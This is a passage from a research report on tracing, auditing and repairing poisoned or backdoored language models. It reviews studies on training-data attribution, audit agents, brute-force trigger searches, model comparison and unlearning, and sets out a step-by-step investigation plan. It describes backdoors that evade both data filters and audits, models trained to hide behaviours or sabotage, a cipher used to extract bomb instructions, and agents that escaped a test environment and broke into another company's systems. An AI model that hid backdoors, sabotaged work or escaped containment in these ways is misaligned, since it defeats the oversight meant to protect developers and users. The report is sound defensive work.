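| Reddy and colleagues, insecure code | 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 |
| Pan and colleagues, commercial models | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues, trigger with harmless uses | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues, RepT on a trigger word | 250 | 5,000 | 20 |
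| Gao and colleagues, main test | 20 | 80,020 | 4,000 |
| Gao and colleagues, large test | 20 | 8 million | 400,000 |
| Web corpus | 250 | 1 billion | 4 million |

No published study appears to have attempted the task in the last row. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search 365 million passages, so attribution can run at roughly that scale, but they were looking for the sources of ordinary facts.

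Small tests can't show how many false alarms a method would raise in a large corpus. RepT's test included only 4,750 clean examples, so it could hardly distinguish a false positive rate of one in 10,000 from zero. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents would produce 100,000 false alarms, or 400 for each poisoned document if 250 were poisoned. CodeTracer limits false alarms by examining at most 500 files, but in a web corpus all 500 might be unpoisoned code with the same security hole.

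Computing the scores is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Reddy and colleagues processed the whole of Tülu 3 in an hour on eight H100 processors, using a 600-million-parameter model and computing gradients for only its last four blocks. At that speed, a billion documents of similar length would take about 8,700 processor-hours. Coalson and colleagues needed 7.5 hours on one H100 for a billion tokens with a 160-million-parameter model, which gives a similar total for a billion documents of 1,000 tokens. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took more than a hundred times as many processor-hours.

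But both shortcuts rely on a small model in place of the one that produced the bad output. This worked for toxicity and general safety, which any language model has learned something about. A small model that hasn't trained on the poisoned documents, however, has no link between a backdoor's trigger and the bad output, so its gradients may not reveal one. In the insecure-code test, the Mistral model's gradients identified the right examples only after it had trained on them. To trace a backdoor, the developer would probably have to train the small model on the same corpus first and make sure that it had learned the same backdoor.

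Pretraining adds difficulties that none of the fine-tuning tests include. The model may have been trained on the poison weeks before the end of training, and post-training has since changed its parameters. A good first experiment would be to run attribution on models whose poison is already known. Souly and colleagues, for example, planted 250 documents in the corpus of a 13-billion-parameter model. The random tokens in those documents would be easy to spot without attribution, so the manual pages and forum answers from Hu and colleagues would make a harder and more realistic test.

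## How do data checks and model audits work together?

Attribution starts from a bad output, and a model audit is a search for one. People or an automated agent question the trained model or inspect its internals, which they can do without the training data.

Data checks and model audits miss different kinds of poison. A trigger usually appears in the poisoned documents, so a data check can find it even if nobody has guessed it, whereas an auditor could ask the model thousands of ordinary questions without setting it off. The poisoned documents in Phantom Transfer look normal, but a model trained on them will often show its preference when asked for its favourite religion or country.

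### What the training data adds to an audit

In March 2025 Anthropic published the results of an auditing game, in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, this comparison doesn't show how much the data contributed.

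In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested the tools separately. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight attack datasets, whose examples all passed content moderation, and on five harmless datasets. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of attacks the agent caught when the score threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

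| What the agent could do | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Question the model from before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read training examples | 23.1% |
| Read examples and question the models | 20.3% |
| Also run the harmful requests in a form suggested by the data | 47.7% |
| Also get a summary of the whole dataset and run programs | 56.2% |

An agent that read the data and questioned the models caught no more attacks than one that only read the data. Detection improved when the agent could take a trigger or code from the data and use it in a full set of harmful requests. In one attack, the training data taught the model to communicate in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

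A few audits can change the exact percentages considerably, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models and a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm. At that rate, the full set of tools caught 56.2% of attacks, but only 4.2% without the ability to run programs. At a 5% false positive rate, the figures were 60.1% and 59.5%, so a few high scores for harmless models explain most of the gap. Repeating audits also raised the detection rate. When agents could only read examples and question the models, a single audit caught 5.6% of attacks, while a second agent that reviewed ten such audits caught 49.4% with no false alarms.

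The agent had the most trouble with subliminal learning, where the training data consisted of number sequences. It also missed a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful until another model summarised every example for it. Using a large model to summarise trillions of pretraining tokens would be far more expensive, so an audit of a pretrained model needs another way to narrow down the documents.

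### Questioning models trained on Phantom Transfer data

Draganov and colleagues audited models trained on data that favoured Ronald Reagan, and models with a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. They asked the models direct questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged a problem.

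| Model | Plain attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions exposed the plain attack even though no filter had reliably stopped it. But the judge often failed to identify what was wrong. It identified the problem as sentiment steering in at most 60% of evaluations for any model, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. It flagged every evaluation of OLMo 2 but never identified sentiment steering or mentioned Reagan. The only clean model in the comparison was Gemma 3, so some of the flags for the other models may reflect how they normally respond.

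Petri, an automated agent that holds long conversations with a model and scores them, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. With its default instructions, it rated how much each model needed attention on a 10-point scale, giving the models with the plain attack between 6.2 and 7.8 and the clean model 6.4.

Among the backdoored models, direct questioning clearly flagged only Gemma 3, and the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The backdoored version had also resisted the data filters, so it can get past both data checks and model audits.

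Better prompts might expose more hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The rate rose to 58.0% when a second model wrote many different text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools for inspecting the model's internals were less effective than the best prompting tools.

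With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and much less often on models that had learned it from example conversations. This is encouraging for finding poison planted in web pages, but each model in the first group had trained on 40,000 documents describing its behaviour. Every model had something to find and the agent could make ten guesses, so the test does not measure false alarms.

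Human auditors still matter. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was hard to pick out among some 2,100 conversations, many of which showed milder problems. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what they were doing.

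### Searching for a trigger without the data

An auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data can try to recover the trigger by brute force. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean copy of the model and does not know whether it is poisoned.

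The best method added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. This is a best case, because the researchers had put the trigger in the list. Trying every token in a model's vocabulary one at a time is feasible, but a three-token trigger has 10¹⁵ possibilities if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Methods that use gradients to search for an effective string never recovered the trigger, but they found other strings that made the model misbehave.

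Hughes and colleagues don't report an overall false alarm rate, but some models produced many false leads. In one Llama model, a typical random token led to harmful answers on 53% of prompts. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens led to harmful answers, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

To separate triggers from false leads, they measured how the behaviour depends on the prompt and the parameters together. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request, θ its parameters and x the prompt. They compute σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x, with and without a candidate c:

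ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) ÷ σ₁(prompt without c)

When the model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls and ρ is low. Keeping only candidates with ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. But Hughes and colleagues give a limit of 0.70 when they describe the method, so it is unclear how well a limit chosen in advance would work.

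Triggers based on a concept can be easier to find than exact phrases. After training on phrases that referred to Joe Biden, one model also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. An auditor would only have to try some prominent American politician.

A model audit can sometimes recover poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce these examples, then looks for strings that recur in them. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always gives the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, the true false positive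 rate could be as high as 20%.

The method depends on traces of the poison appearing when the model writes freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated passages was related to it. Even one memorised passage could still be useful to a developer who has the corpus, because they could search for its source.

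*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, in which an auditor can identify a hidden behaviour without looking for its trigger, by fine-tuning the model on examples of similar behaviour. The auditor therefore has to suspect the right kind of behaviour, and the method's error rates are unknown.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

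Some poison affects only one kind of task, such as a brand name that appears whenever the model writes verse. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for it by comparing the fine-tuned model with the model it was made from:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task, and keep the three tasks on which their next-token predictions differ most.
2. Sample answers to those tasks from both models. Report poisoning if some phrase of up to six words appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers but in none of the old model's, leaving out words copied from the prompt.

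The method was tested on 108 Llama models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. It named the right task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 models where the attack had succeeded. Many of the other attacks had hardly worked. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. One poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its poems. A developer who learned this from an audit could search the training data for "Guatemala" and would probably find the poisoned examples within minutes.

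The method needs a fairly complete list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. It also found fewer attacks when the clean data covered more of the listed tasks, because ordinary fine-tuning then changed the model's predictions on many of them. In a test on 12 models, it made eight correct reports with 20 clean tasks, but at most two with 40 or 100.

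Poison in pretraining data poses a more basic problem, because developers have no clean earlier version of the model to compare it with. They could use the previous generation, but the two models would differ in thousands of harmless ways.

### From an odd output to its source

Suppose a user reports that a coding agent ran an unwanted command. The developer could investigate as follows, provided that the records exist.

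1. Reproduce the output. This requires the exact model version and the full conversation, including hidden instructions and any web pages the agent read. If the command disappears when one of those pages is removed, the page probably caused it, not the training data.
2. Search for the trigger by deleting parts of the prompt and checking whether the agent still runs the command. If the trigger is one short phrase, each test can rule out about half of the remaining text, so ten tests could narrow 4,000 tokens down to about four.
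3. Trace the behaviour to candidate documents. Testing the trigger on checkpoints saved during training shows when the behaviour appeared. If the record of the training order survives, the developer can set aside everything the model read later. They can then search the rest for the trigger and the command, and compute influence scores for the matches. This requires an exact snapshot of the corpus as the model read it, after cleaning and any rewriting, because the live web pages may have changed.
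4. Check where the candidates came from, using their addresses, crawl dates and any account names. Influence scores provide only leads, but several leads from one recently registered site would be strong evidence.
5. Remove everything from that source, including documents with low scores, since copies of the same poison can hide one another's influence. The developer also needs to know which synthetic documents a model wrote from that source's pages.
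6. Train a model without the removed documents to confirm that they caused the behaviour.

The last step doesn't have to repeat the full training run, because a small model can learn a backdoor from about as many documents as a large one. The largest model in the gibberish experiment, with 13 billion parameters, took about 470 times as much computation to train as the smallest. A developer could train two small models on the same clean text and add the suspect documents to the training data of only one. If only that model runs the command after the trigger, the documents can cause the behaviour. The clean text should be similar to the real corpus, because some poison works only in combination with clean examples.

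This would not show that the developer had found all the poison, because an attacker may have used a second website. To check, the developer could train the small model on everything left in the corpus and try the trigger again. That would take about a twentieth of the computation used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. This test is less reliable for planted opinions, which may depend on the share of poisoned text and on the size of the model.

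Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but mainly on fine-tuning data. A company that kept only the final model and a list of web addresses could not confidently go beyond the second step.

### Repairing the model

Retraining without the poison is the surest repair, but it can cost as much as the original run. Restarting from a checkpoint may save part of that cost. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents at random, the model would train on the first after only about 0.4% of the run, so restarting from a completely clean checkpoint would save almost nothing. But the gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, and the model would have trained on only that many by the 40% mark. The developer might be able to restart from there with the remaining poison removed. Nobody has tested this, and the model would still have learned something from those 100 documents.

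Continued training on good examples takes far less computation. Souly and colleagues nearly removed their German backdoor this way, but they knew the trigger and its effect. A developer whose investigation has found both is in the same position. Longer training may make the repair last longer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small networks trained to stop using some of the rules of an artificial grammar. The longer this training lasted, the more steps the networks needed to relearn the rules. It is unclear whether a language model's backdoor would respond the same way.

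Unlearning methods try to remove specific information from a trained model, for example by training it to predict certain text less well. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the information was really gone. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others that it could not work out from the first group. They measured how much came back by comparison with the original model:

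recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would by itself keep the rate above zero, but accuracy returned close to its original level, so most of the facts were still in the model. Facts from a separate fine-tuning stage may be easier to remove, so Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

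*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can bring back text it had unlearned, even when the data does not include that text. This may happen because unlearning mainly changes how the model produces its output. In a test described in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning left the model's internal representations almost unchanged through the first two thirds of its layers. A planted falsehood that a developer had made the model unlearn might therefore reappear when a customer fine-tuned the model for another purpose.

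The most direct evidence on poison comes from tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited in *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". The data to be forgotten consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and unlearning often failed to remove the planted behaviour across several attacks and kinds of model. So even tracing a bad output to every poisoned document behind it would not guarantee that the model could be repaired without retraining.

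Deleting parts of the network is no more dependable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers from their models, the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10% or less, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Removing 90% of the network lowered the models' scores on the knowledge test to chance, yet a backdoor that made answers negative worked more often than before.

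### When the corpus is secret

Outside auditors can rarely trace a bad output back to a document, because most developers keep their training data private. They can still combine data checks with model audits by searching public data. Many developers use Common Crawl, so an auditor who found a document there linking a trigger to a malicious command could try the trigger on any commercial model. If the model produced the command, that would be strong evidence that it had trained on such text. If it did not, the developer might have filtered out the document, or the model might have trained on too few copies to learn the behaviour.

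An auditor could also send the developer a list of suspicious phrases and websites and ask how often each appears in the corpus. The developer would not have to hand over the data, but the auditor would have to trust the answer. An evaluator working inside the company could run the search themselves.

Goyal and colleagues studied whether auditors can make up for limited access to a model with more queries or computing power. For measuring unfair treatment of two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. Access mattered most for detecting a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The experiments used small classifiers and varied the number of queries but not access to the training data, so we don't know how many extra queries could make up for not seeing that data.

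Even after a serious incident, outsiders may learn little. Goyal and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. California's law covers only a narrow class of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it did not require OpenAI to report the incident. A developer that found a planted brand preference in its model would presumably not have to report it either.

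The summaries that the European Union requires are too coarse for an auditor to check whether a particular page was in the corpus. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, an outsider with enough computing power could search the documents and train a new model without a suspicious source.
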